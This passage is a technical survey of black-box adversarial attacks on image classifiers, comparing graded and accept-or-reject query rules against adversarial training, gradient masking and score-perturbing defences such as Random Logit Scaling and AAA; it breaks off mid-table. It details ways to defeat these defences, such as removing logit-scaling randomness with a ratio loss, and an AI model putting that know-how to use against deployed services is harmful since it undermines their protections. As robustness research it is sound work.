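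$$m \ge \ln(1/p)\;e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

patterns, for some constant $C \ge 1$. With $C = 1$, a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image takes about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ patterns for an even chance of success. (The paper prints this as $1.5^{13}$, which would be only 195.) The bound is loose, and a direct calculation gives about 47 million. By Ma and colleagues' formula, averaging the signs from about 50 probes gives the same cosine.

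This enormous gap overstates the advantage of averaging over a real accept-or-reject attack. The theorem's patterns are independent, whereas RayS keeps each successful flip and builds on it, so small gains add up. The second theorem comes closer to the real attack. It compares the final pattern $\hat{d}$ with the gradient's signs:

$$\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L})^\top \hat{d} \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1 - \varpi)$$

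The left side is the number of matching signs minus the number of mismatches. On the right, $\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes, $G_{\max}$ is an upper limit on each one, and $\varpi$ is the total error from choosing blocks that weren't the best available. If the average absolute slope is 5% of $G_{\max}$ and $\varpi$ is 0, the theorem guarantees that 52.5% of the signs match. If $\varpi$ is 1 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing useful, and it doesn't show that $\varpi$ stays small.

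The paper's own attack, DPAttack, tries to reduce the number of dimensions and the block errors, the two problems identified in the theorems. The attacker makes a starting pattern without any queries by dividing the original image into small blocks, measuring how much each wave frequency varies from block to block, drawing random noise with the same variation and keeping only its signs. On ResNet-50, the mean L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 along these starting patterns, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern and 0.518 for RayS's.

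DPAttack then flips groups of neighbouring values that have the same sign, instead of cutting the image into equal parts. Depending on the block size, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 groups in place of 150,528 single values. A group is also less likely to contain values whose gradients have opposite signs and cancel. DPAttack therefore improves its estimate of the gradient's signs by changing the candidates, while keeping an accept-or-reject search.

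### When do the queries spent on estimation repay themselves?

With its published settings, HopSkipJump uses $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$. Each round also takes 26 queries for the binary search and one to test the step, so the attacker completes about five steps in the first 1,000 queries and about 26 in the first 10,000.

Ma and colleagues measured how the perturbation shrinks in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. SurFree, which doesn't estimate a gradient, is a useful comparison. These are mean L2 norms for 1,000 images:

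| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 51.7 | 38.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 13.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 75.4 | 44.5 | 20.6 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 86.7 | 48.2 | 18.3 | 11.1 | 8.8 |

SurFree leads for at least the first 2,000 queries, but both estimating attacks have overtaken it by query 5,000. The order also reverses between 2,000 and 5,000 queries on a vision transformer, and between 4,000 and 6,000 on Swin Transformer. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries would therefore do better with SurFree than with either estimating attack.

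The number of directions probed per estimate involves the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues ran Prior-OPT on Swin Transformer with 20 to 200 directions. Using fewer directions worked better early in the attack and worse later. One likely reason is that the image moves a long way at first, so an estimate soon goes out of date. Later, the image moves less, and using fewer directions means a larger share of the queries goes to binary searches.

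A flat-boundary calculation suggests that estimation should become worthwhile much sooner. For small cosines, the best possible step reduces the distance in proportion to the square of the cosine. Signs retain 80% of the cosine that exact slopes would give, so each probe yields about 64% of the reduction available from finding the best angle in that direction. SurFree gets the full reduction, but to make more progress per query it would have to find the angle in fewer than 1.6 queries, and its binary searches alone usually take more than that.

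SurFree's early lead may come from its wave-pattern proposals, since HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT probe the whole space of pixel values. The 2026 results for QEBA, which resembles HopSkipJump but draws its probes from a smaller space, support this. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, QEBA's mean norm was 16.5, less than half SurFree's 38.5. But in Maho and colleagues' test, SurFree was slightly ahead of QEBA after the same number of queries. The 2026 paper lists SurFree as not using a reduced space, so the two tests may have used different versions of it.

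## How does adversarial training affect each rule?

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model while training it. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower its training loss, a measure of its errors on the training images. In adversarial training, the developer first changes each image within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ to make that loss as high as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. With weights $\theta$ and training loss $\ell$, the goal is

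$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The developer has the weights, so the inner attack can use the true gradient. This attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the gradient, or along its signs for an L-infinity budget, and projects the image back into the budget. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) count adversarial training among the few defences that no attack had defeated.

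### Distance, slopes and curvature

The distance to the decision boundary is the easiest of the three to check. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked two ImageNet classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one of them adversarially trained. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a single attack fooled the ordinary model on 90% of images, so the boundary was within 4/255 of at least those images. On the adversarially trained model, even AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that mostly use the weights, succeeded on only 44% of images. For most of the others, the boundary is probably more than 4/255 away.

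The effect on the slopes is an inference from this distance. If the loss is roughly linear up to the boundary, the margin equals the L-infinity distance multiplied by the sum of the absolute slopes, so a larger distance means gentler slopes for the same margin. The margin may shrink too, since Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *RobustBench* that adversarially robust models are markedly underconfident.

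Suppose an ordinary model has a margin of 0.9 and a boundary 0.5/255 away, while an adversarially trained one has a margin of 0.3 and a boundary 6/255 away. The absolute slopes sum to 459 in the first model and about 13 in the second, a 36-fold drop. If the slopes follow a bell curve over 150,528 colour values, a typical NES probe of size 0.001 changes the loss by about 0.0015 in the first model and 0.00004 in the second. If scores are rounded to four decimals, the attacker would usually see the first change but often miss the second. A random pattern that shifts every value by 8/255, as large as many accept-or-reject candidates, would change the second model's loss by about 0.0013.

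Curvature is the least certain of the three. Djilani and colleagues suggest that adversarial training smooths the loss, but they don't measure its curvature. The acceptance rate depends on the ratio of curvature to slope. In the earlier theoretical model, about 54% of directions pass at the best fixed step. If adversarial training halved both the slopes and the curvature, this share would stay the same, but each accepted step would make half as much progress. The share would fall to 22% if training halved only the slopes, and rise to 76% if it halved the slopes and cut the curvature to a quarter.

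### How accurate must the attacker be?

With exact scores, gentler slopes don't make the estimated direction less accurate, because multiplying every slope by the same factor leaves the direction unchanged. The greater distance to the boundary is a bigger problem. A simple calculation (not from any of the papers) shows how much bigger.

Assume again that the loss is linear and the slopes follow a bell curve. If the attacker's estimate has a cosine of $\rho$ with the true gradient, moving every value by the full budget according to the estimate's signs achieves a share $\rho$ of the reduction that perfect signs would give. With the boundary at distance $r$, the attacker needs a share of at least $r/\epsilon$. Measuring $q$ perpendicular random directions gives a cosine of about $\sqrt{q/d}$, so the attacker needs

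$$q \ge d\left(\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

With signs alone, the cosine is again about 20% lower, so an accept-or-reject attacker needs 57% more directions, at 1.5 queries each instead of just over one. For an ImageNet-sized input, this gives:

| Distance to boundary, as a share of the budget | Signs that must be right | Queries, graded | Queries, accept-or-reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 51.6% | 380 | 890 |
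| 1/10 | 53.2% | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 1/5 | 56.4% | 6,000 | 14,200 |
| 2/5 | 63.1% | 24,000 | 56,700 |

Doubling the distance to the boundary quadruples the queries both attackers need, so a more distant boundary doesn't favour either rule in this model. Real attacks often need far fewer queries because they propose squares, smooth patterns or a surrogate's gradient instead of uniformly random directions. Those proposals may lose some of their advantage on an adversarially trained model, which can make the choice of proposal more important than the choice of rule.

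### When a model hides its slopes

A defence can also make PGD fail without moving the boundary, by making the slopes near the image vanish or point the wrong way. Researchers call this gradient masking, and adversarial training can cause it too. Djilani and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on small perturbations masked the gradient, and an attack with twice the budget defeated the defence.

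Extreme confidence is one way to mask a gradient. If a two-class model's logits differ by 20, the wrong class has a probability of about two in a billion, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1. A small probe that narrows the gap to 19.9 changes nothing the attacker can see, but a large move that narrows it to 5 lowers the probability to 0.993. Dividing every logit by ten would make the small probe's effect visible too, without changing any labels.

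Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 defence using PGD with the cross-entropy loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack measured the model's robustness much more accurately. They also propose a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that the scale of the logits does not affect it. With logits of 10, 8 and 5, the ratio is 2/5, and multiplying all three by ten does not change it. A graded black-box attacker who sees precise logits could use the same loss to avoid adjusting the step size to the scores.

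If the loss has ripples, a small probe can be misleading even when the scores are exact. Suppose the loss after moving a distance $t$ in some direction is $0.5 - 2t + 0.01\sin(400t)$. It falls over long distances, but the ripple makes it rise at first.

| Distance moved | Loss | Slope estimated from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 0.001 | 0.502 | +1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.307 | −1.9 |

A graded attacker with a probe size of 0.001 concludes that the loss rises in this direction and moves the opposite way. An accept-or-reject attacker who tests a move of 0.1 sees the loss fall from 0.500 to 0.307 and keeps the move. The decision rule only partly explains this difference, because the two attackers also test different distances. An accept-or-reject attacker with steps of 0.001 would also turn back and get stuck in the ripple after about 0.003. A graded attacker with a probe size of 0.1 would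 find the right direction.

The accept-or-reject rule makes large trial movements safer, because the attacker moves only to points it has already tested. A graded attacker moves to an untested point, and the average slope over a large probe may be a poor guide to the loss at that point.

### Square Attack on masked and adversarially trained models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an MNIST model that had been through adversarial training with an L-infinity budget. They attacked it with L2 budgets instead, a setting in which gradient masking makes PGD unreliable. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the model's accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker:

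| Attack | Decision rule | L2 budget 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 random starts | Uses the true gradient | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits | Graded | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | Accept-or-reject | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Square Attack did far better than PGD with the true gradient, but SimBA and SignHunter did worse than Bandits at every budget, so an acceptance test alone is not enough to overcome masking. SimBA changes one pixel at a time. SignHunter spreads its changes evenly, which limits them to 0.09 per pixel at an L2 budget of 2.5. The model had learned to withstand evenly spread changes, and kept about 88% accuracy against the best known attacks even when every pixel could change by 0.3. Square Attack can instead concentrate its changes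 in a few places.

Results on two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, are also mixed. Clean logit pairing trains a model to give similar logits to different images, and logit squeezing trains it to keep its logits small. With L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, these accuracies remained:

| Defence | PGD, one start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
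|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

One run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries came close to PGD with 10,000 random starts on MNIST and with 100 on CIFAR-10. Of the other two black-box attacks, the graded one did better on MNIST and the accept-or-reject one did better on CIFAR-10.

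Square Attack can also rival gradient-based attacks when a model is genuinely robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two standard adversarially trained MNIST models with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25% on the first model, close to the best gradient-based result of 88.13%. On the second, it lowered accuracy to 92.58%, beating the previous best of 93.33%. But they ran the attack up to 50 times per image with 20,000 queries per run, for a total of up to a million queries per image. That is practical for a researcher measuring robustness, but probably not for an attacker who pays for each query.

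### Why AutoAttack includes it

Developers had often tested their defences only with PGD or weaker versions of it, so a defence that made PGD fail could look robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to prevent this. It combines four different attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. The third, FAB, uses the gradient to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, with a single run of 5,000 queries. AutoAttack tries each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

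The PGD versions in AutoAttack also use an acceptance rate, but only to set the step length. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss, the attacker halves the step and restarts from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Measured accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

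Square Attack's result also helps reveal gradient masking. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them, so a black-box attack that succeeds where gradient-based ones fail suggests that the gradient is misleading. In an example from Croce and colleagues, Square Attack lowered a model's accuracy by more than 10 points, to 18.5%, after the other three attacks in AutoAttack had finished. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.4%.

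Square Attack can't fully replace a useful gradient, though. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack, excludes models whose gradients are generally zero. Croce and colleagues explain that such models can be tested only with black-box attacks, which are usually weaker, or with attacks designed for each defence.

### RobustBlack: do black-box attacks fail against simple adversarial training?

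Djilani and colleagues revised *RobustBlack* in February 2026. Its abstract describes 13 black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet, although its tables list 14 attacks and nine robust models. Most of the attacks compute a perturbation on a surrogate and send only the result to the target. Four use the target's replies:

- **Square Attack** is the usual accept-or-reject attack with scores.
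- **SignFlip** is a label-only attack. The attacker shrinks the perturbation, flips a few of its signs at random and keeps the result if the model still misclassifies it.
- **TREMBA** uses NES, a graded method, to search the internal space of a perturbation generator that the attacker has trained on surrogates.
- **BASES** uses the replies to adjust how much weight each of ten surrogates gets in producing the perturbation.

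These are the success rates on 5,000 images with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with AutoAttack for comparison:

| Attack | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-18, adversarially trained | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Swin-L, stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | below 40% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
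| TREMBA | 89.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

(The paper is inconsistent about Square Attack's 79%. Elsewhere it gives this figure for a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries.) Swin-L is a large transformer whose developers combined adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced black-box attacks struggle against simple adversarial training. Their results support this for the settings they tested, but several of those settings weakened the attacks. Square Attack and SignFlip had only 1,000 queries per image, a fifth of what Square Attack gets in AutoAttack. Square Attack also began with squares covering 80% of the image, while its designers used 5% on ImageNet.

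The paper tries to rule out a shortage of queries, but mainly with TREMBA and BASES. Quadrupling their search budgets on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed TREMBA's success rate from 3.6% to 5.2% and BASES's from 2.8% to 2.6%. Both attacks used surrogates with ordinary training, so the larger budgets may only have let them try more perturbations that suit ordinary models. The same test on Square Attack would have been more informative.

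Replacing the surrogates with robust ones had a much larger effect. BASES's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's, and TREMBA's rose from 1.3% to 4.4%. On the undefended ResNet-50, the same change lowered BASES from 81% to 18% and TREMBA from 90% to 68%. Djilani and colleagues also found that the gradients of robust models resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary models. Much of the failure therefore came from candidate perturbations that didn't suit the target.

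AutoAttack's success rate is a rough estimate of the highest rate any attack could have reached. Square Attack succeeded about 33% to 41% as often as AutoAttack on the three robust models in the table. So its success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 79% to 16% both because few adversarial examples exist within the budget and because it missed many of those that do.

*RobustBlack* can't be used to tell which rule is less affected by adversarial training. It doesn't test SimBA, Bandits, HopSkipJump or pixel-space NES, and TREMBA differs from Square Attack in its decision rule and almost everything else.

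### Changing the acceptance test during the attack

In May 2026, Tariolle and Yger proposed a change to the acceptance test. With opportunistic target selection, the attacker begins with the usual untargeted attack, then picks the wrong class with the highest score and tries to raise that class's score for the rest of the attack. In SimBA, the attacker then accepts a candidate if it raises the target class's probability, rather than if it lowers the true class's probability.

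Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and a candidate changes them to 0.51 and 0.24. The original SimBA test rejects the candidate because the probability of "cat" has risen. The new test accepts it because the probability of "dog" has risen, and the margin between the two has fallen from 0.30 to 0.27.

They tested three attacks on 100 images for each of five ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Square Attack used cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. These are the success rates:

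| Attack | Decision rule | Five models, original | Five models, opportunistic | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Accept-or-reject | 67% | 75% | 43% | 70% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 96% | 99% | 81% | 94% |
| Bandits | Graded | 37% | 34% | 25% | 24% |

The choice of target class affects success much more than when the attack switches to it. Targeting a random wrong class reduced success on ResNet-50 to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, well below the original attacks. Switching after 5 iterations worked about as well as after 500. SimBA always settled on the class that ranked second on the unaltered image.

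Bandits didn't benefit from the new test, which fits Tariolle and Yger's view that its gradient estimate already guides it well enough. However, it is the only graded attack they tested, and it had 5,000 iterations while the others had 10,000. Square Attack with the margin loss didn't benefit either, so the choice of loss can make the test redundant even when the decision rule stays the same.

The new test made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Across both models and all versions of the test, SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. The paper gives no result for Bandits on these models. *RobustBlack* reports lower success rates for Square Attack on the same two models, 16% to 21%. Tariolle and Yger allowed twice the perturbation and about ten times as many queries, so their results at least show that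 *RobustBlack*'s rates depend on its settings.

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, most images were either successfully attacked within 100 iterations or survived until the limit. Only 9 or 10 were in between, where a better test could save many queries or turn a failure into a success. Tariolle and Yger regard the surviving images as impossible to attack within the budget, partly because almost the same images survived every version. But all the versions use the same proposals, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. In *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack succeeded more than twice as often as Square Attack on this model, although with a smaller budget. Running AutoAttack on the surviving images would show how many have adversarial examples that the black-box attacks missed.

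## How do noisy or altered outputs affect each rule?

Both rules depend on small differences between scores, so a service can slow an attacker down by making those differences unreliable. It can do this without retraining the model, either by adding randomness to its replies or by reshaping its scores with a fixed formula. Most of these defences never change the predicted label and so have no effect on label-only attacks.

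### Noise matters relative to the probe

Qin and colleagues propose Random Noise Defense, which adds fresh noise to every input before the model classifies it. When the attacker submits $x$, the model classifies $x + \nu v$, where the defender chooses $\nu$ and each entry of $v$ is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The noise changes with each query, so submitting the same image twice gives different scores.

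The protection depends on the ratio $\nu/\mu$ of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe size. If the loss is linear with a gradient of length $\|g\|$, the noise typically changes each reading by $\nu\|g\|$, and a probe along a random direction drawn in the same way changes it by $\mu\|g\|$. The ratio of these changes is $\nu/\mu$, regardless of the steepness of the loss or the number of pixels.

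For graded attacks, Qin and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most proportional to $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$. For accept-or-reject attacks, they prove that the chance of a wrong comparison is at most

$$\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h(x)|}$$

where $L_0$ limits the steepness of the loss and $h(x)$ is the true change in loss. Both results are upper limits, so neither guarantees any protection. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, make this criticism and note that a defender needs lower limits.

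With a linear loss and random directions, the effect of noise can be calculated directly (this calculation isn't from either paper). Suppose the noise in a measured slope has $n$ times the variance of the slopes themselves. The cosine between a graded attacker's estimate and the true gradient then falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1+n}$, so the attacker needs $1+n$ times as many directions to compensate. If an accept-or-reject attacker judges each candidate by one noisy comparison, its expected progress per candidate also falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1+n}$.

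| Noise divided by probe size | Growth in Qin and colleagues' limit | Directions needed, current image against candidate | Directions needed, plus against minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.02 times | 1.005 times |
| 1 | 5.8 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 15 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 20 | 858 times | 801 times | 201 times |

In this model, noise harms both rules equally at the same probe size. However, a graded attacker can use a longer probe without taking a longer step, while an accept-or-reject attacker moves the full length of any probe it accepts.

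### Results for Random Noise Defense

Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's probe size, and the number of times it repeated each query, to give the attacker the best result. The table shows how often each attack failed within 10,000 queries. The noise $\nu$ was 0.02 on the ordinary ImageNet model and 0.05 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. SimBA had an L2 budget, and the other attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

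| Attack | Decision rule | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Graded | 0.0% | 24.5% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Bandits | Graded | 2.0% | 53.6% | 62.3% | 89.1% |
| SimBA | Accept-or-reject | 28.1% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 91.2% |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | 3.0% | 31.4% | 47.6% | 73.7% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 0.0% | 10.1% | 49.9% | 73.0% |

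The size of the change each attack tests explains the ranking better than its decision rule does. With $\nu = 0.02$, the noise in the difference between two readings is about $0.028\|g\|$. A two-sided NES probe of 0.01 typically produces a difference of $0.02\|g\|$, and one of Square Attack's first squares produces about $0.016\|g\|$. A single-pixel SimBA step of 0.2 produces only about $0.0005\|g\|$, so the noise hides it almost completely. Bandits compares two images that differ only by a small correction to its current direction, which probably explains why it does much worse than NES.

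Square Attack also becomes more vulnerable as its squares shrink. By this estimate, a square of 3 by 3 pixels changes the loss by only about $0.001\|g\|$. Real squares change it more because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, but comparisons late in the attack are still much less reliable than early ones.

An attacker can respond to noise by using larger probes. On a CIFAR-10 model, NES almost never failed when noise and probe size were both 0.01. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Byun, Go and Kim, overestimated how well small input noise protects a model.

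Probes can't grow indefinitely, because the loss function curves over longer distances. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5% to 23% for NES and from 5% to 26% for Bandits. For Square Attack, raising the square size $\mu$ from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet and from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning a model on noisy images makes it more tolerant of noise, so the defender can add more. With fine-tuning and $\nu = 0.05$, the CIFAR-10 model kept 92.4% accuracy and NES failed on 52% of images, compared with 5% at $\nu = 0.02$ without fine-tuning.

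An adversarially trained model also tolerates more noise. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to such a model raised Square Attack's failure rate by 23.1 points and lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4%. Qin and colleagues describe the 23.1 points as a gain in robust accuracy. If the failure rate covers only images the model classified correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack on all images rose by about 19 points, from 45% to 64%.

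### One noisy comparison

Suppose each reading of the loss has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a candidate truly lowers the loss by 0.002. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.014. The attacker therefore measures a decrease only about 56% of the time.

The attacker can query both images repeatedly and compare the averages. With 50 readings of each (100 queries in total), the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.002, and the comparison is right about 84% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 270 queries.

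A false acceptance moves the attacker a whole step in the wrong direction. SimBA can't reverse that step later, while Square Attack may overwrite it. In a graded attack that averages 25 directions, one bad slope contributes only one twenty-fifth of the sum, and the errors partly cancel. But all 25 slopes contain noise, so the two rules lose the same amount overall in the linear calculation.

That calculation assumes the attacker takes a new reading of the current image for every comparison. SimBA and Square Attack instead reuse the reading from when they accepted the image. Suppose the current image has a true loss of 0.500, but the attacker's stored reading is 0.480. The attacker will accept a candidate with a true loss of 0.498 only if its reading is below 0.480, which happens 3.6% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to try about 28 such candidates, on average, to accept one.

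Each acceptance also replaces the stored reading with a lower one, so the threshold never rises. A graded attacker who makes a new estimate at every step has no such threshold. An accept-or-reject attacker can avoid the problem by querying the current image again alongside each candidate, which roughly doubles the number of queries.

### Does averaging help within a fixed number of queries?

An attacker who averages $M$ readings reduces the noise but can test fewer directions. In the linear model, the total number of queries is proportional to $M + n$, so it is lowest at $M = 1$, when the attacker uses every query to try a new direction instead of repeating one.

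Qin and colleagues tested averaging with a limit of 10,000 queries. The noise was 0.02, and NES used a probe of 0.001. These are the failure rates:

| Attack | Decision rule | CIFAR-10, 1 reading | CIFAR-10, 10 readings | ImageNet, 1 reading | ImageNet, 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Graded | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZOsignSGD | Graded | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandits | Graded | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
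| SimBA | Accept-or-reject | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |

On ImageNet, averaging made NES and ZOsignSGD worse, as the model predicts, but it more than halved Square Attack's failures on both datasets. One likely reason is that averaging makes extremely lucky readings rarer, so stored readings block fewer good candidates. The pattern has exceptions: Bandits also improved, and ECO, another accept-or-reject attack, got worse on both datasets.

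Even with unlimited queries, averaging recovers only the mean loss over the defender's noise, which is a blurred version of the true loss. When Qin and colleagues had NES average ten readings and gave it ten times as many queries to cover them, its ImageNet failure rate fell only from 76.2% to 69.1%.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, leaves the input unchanged and multiplies all the logits by a positive random number $m$. The defender draws a new $m$ for each query, for example between 0.5 and 10. The order of the classes stays the same, but confidence in the top class rises or falls.

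Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 2.0 logits and a candidate reduces the lead to 1.9. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the candidate wins a single comparison only about 53% of the time. If the attacker draws $m = 0.55$ for the current image and stores the resulting lead of 1.1, the better candidate can beat it only if its own $m$ is below 0.58, which has a probability of 0.8%.

The next table shows success rates within 10,000 queries on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05:

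| Attack | Decision rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Graded | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| ZOsignSGD | Graded | 79.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Bandits | Graded | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

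Scaling reduces the success of both rules. Extra queries help little. In another test with the wider range, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square Attack's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%. We would expect this if the attacker either succeeds early or gets stuck on a lucky reading.

Normal users get the same labels but less trustworthy confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrower range and to 0.045 with the wider one. Input noise of 0.02 also raised it to 0.045.

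Averaging is the only informed attack that the paper tests against its own defence. For Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with the narrower range, averaging 10 readings per image raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, and averaging 100 raised it to 74%. With input noise of 0.01, averaging 10 readings gave a success rate of 83%.

An attacker who knows the defence can remove the randomness with far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* assumes that the service returns the scaled logits. Croce and Hein's loss, described in the previous section, divides the margin by another gap between logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change it. The attacker therefore needs only one query to remove the randomness, and can use this loss with either decision rule. This requires at least three classes and scores precise enough to compute the gaps. The paper doesn't test this attack.

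### AAA: making progress look like failure

A defender can also mislead the attacker without randomness. Sizhe Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 with AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers". It changes the scores so that the margin the attacker sees follows a chosen curve. In the linear version, a true margin $L$ appears as

$$2\tau\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor + \tau - L$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down and $\tau$ sets the length of each interval. With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 8 appears as 10, and a true margin of 7 appears as 11. An accept-or-reject attacker rejects the improvement. A graded attacker measures every slope with the wrong sign, and averaging more directions only makes the wrong direction more precise.

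The attacker can defeat this version by maximising the apparent margin instead of minimising it. AAA-sine therefore mixes rising and falling stretches. Its published formula simplifies to

$$L + \alpha\tau\sin(2\pi L/\tau)$$

With the default $\alpha = 0.7$, the apparent margin rises as the true margin falls over about 43% of each interval. If $\tau$ is 6, an attacker at a low point of the apparent margin must reduce the true margin by about 4.2 in a single step to find a lower one.

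AAA-sine lowered the success rates of attacks using either rule on ResNet-50. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that Square Attack fell from 100% to 57% and SignHunter from 100% to 41%. Javeri and colleagues report that Bandits fell from 87% to 38% with a limit of 1,000 queries. Labels almost always stay the same, and the calibration error on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.027 to 0.022. The defence adds computing time because its standard settings run 100 optimisation steps for each reply.

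Two papers from 2026 independently found that an attacker can succeed more often against AAA by alternately minimising the apparent margin until progress stops and maximising it until progress stops again. *Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 46% to 81%, but also raised the average number of queries from 115 to 2,946. Fu and colleagues tested a similar tactic on the ImageNet classifier RegNet-Y. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version.

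### Dashed Line Defense: two branches in every interval

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers in both directions. It also divides the true margin into intervals of length $\tau$, but each interval has an upper and a lower branch. If $b$ is the start of the interval, the apparent margin is

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) \quad\text{or}\quad b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

On the upper branch, a better candidate has a lower apparent margin. On the lower branch, it has a higher one. The defence switches between the branches every 2% of the interval. With the published settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, an attacker might see these values:

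| True margin | Branch | Apparent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | Lower | 7.02 |
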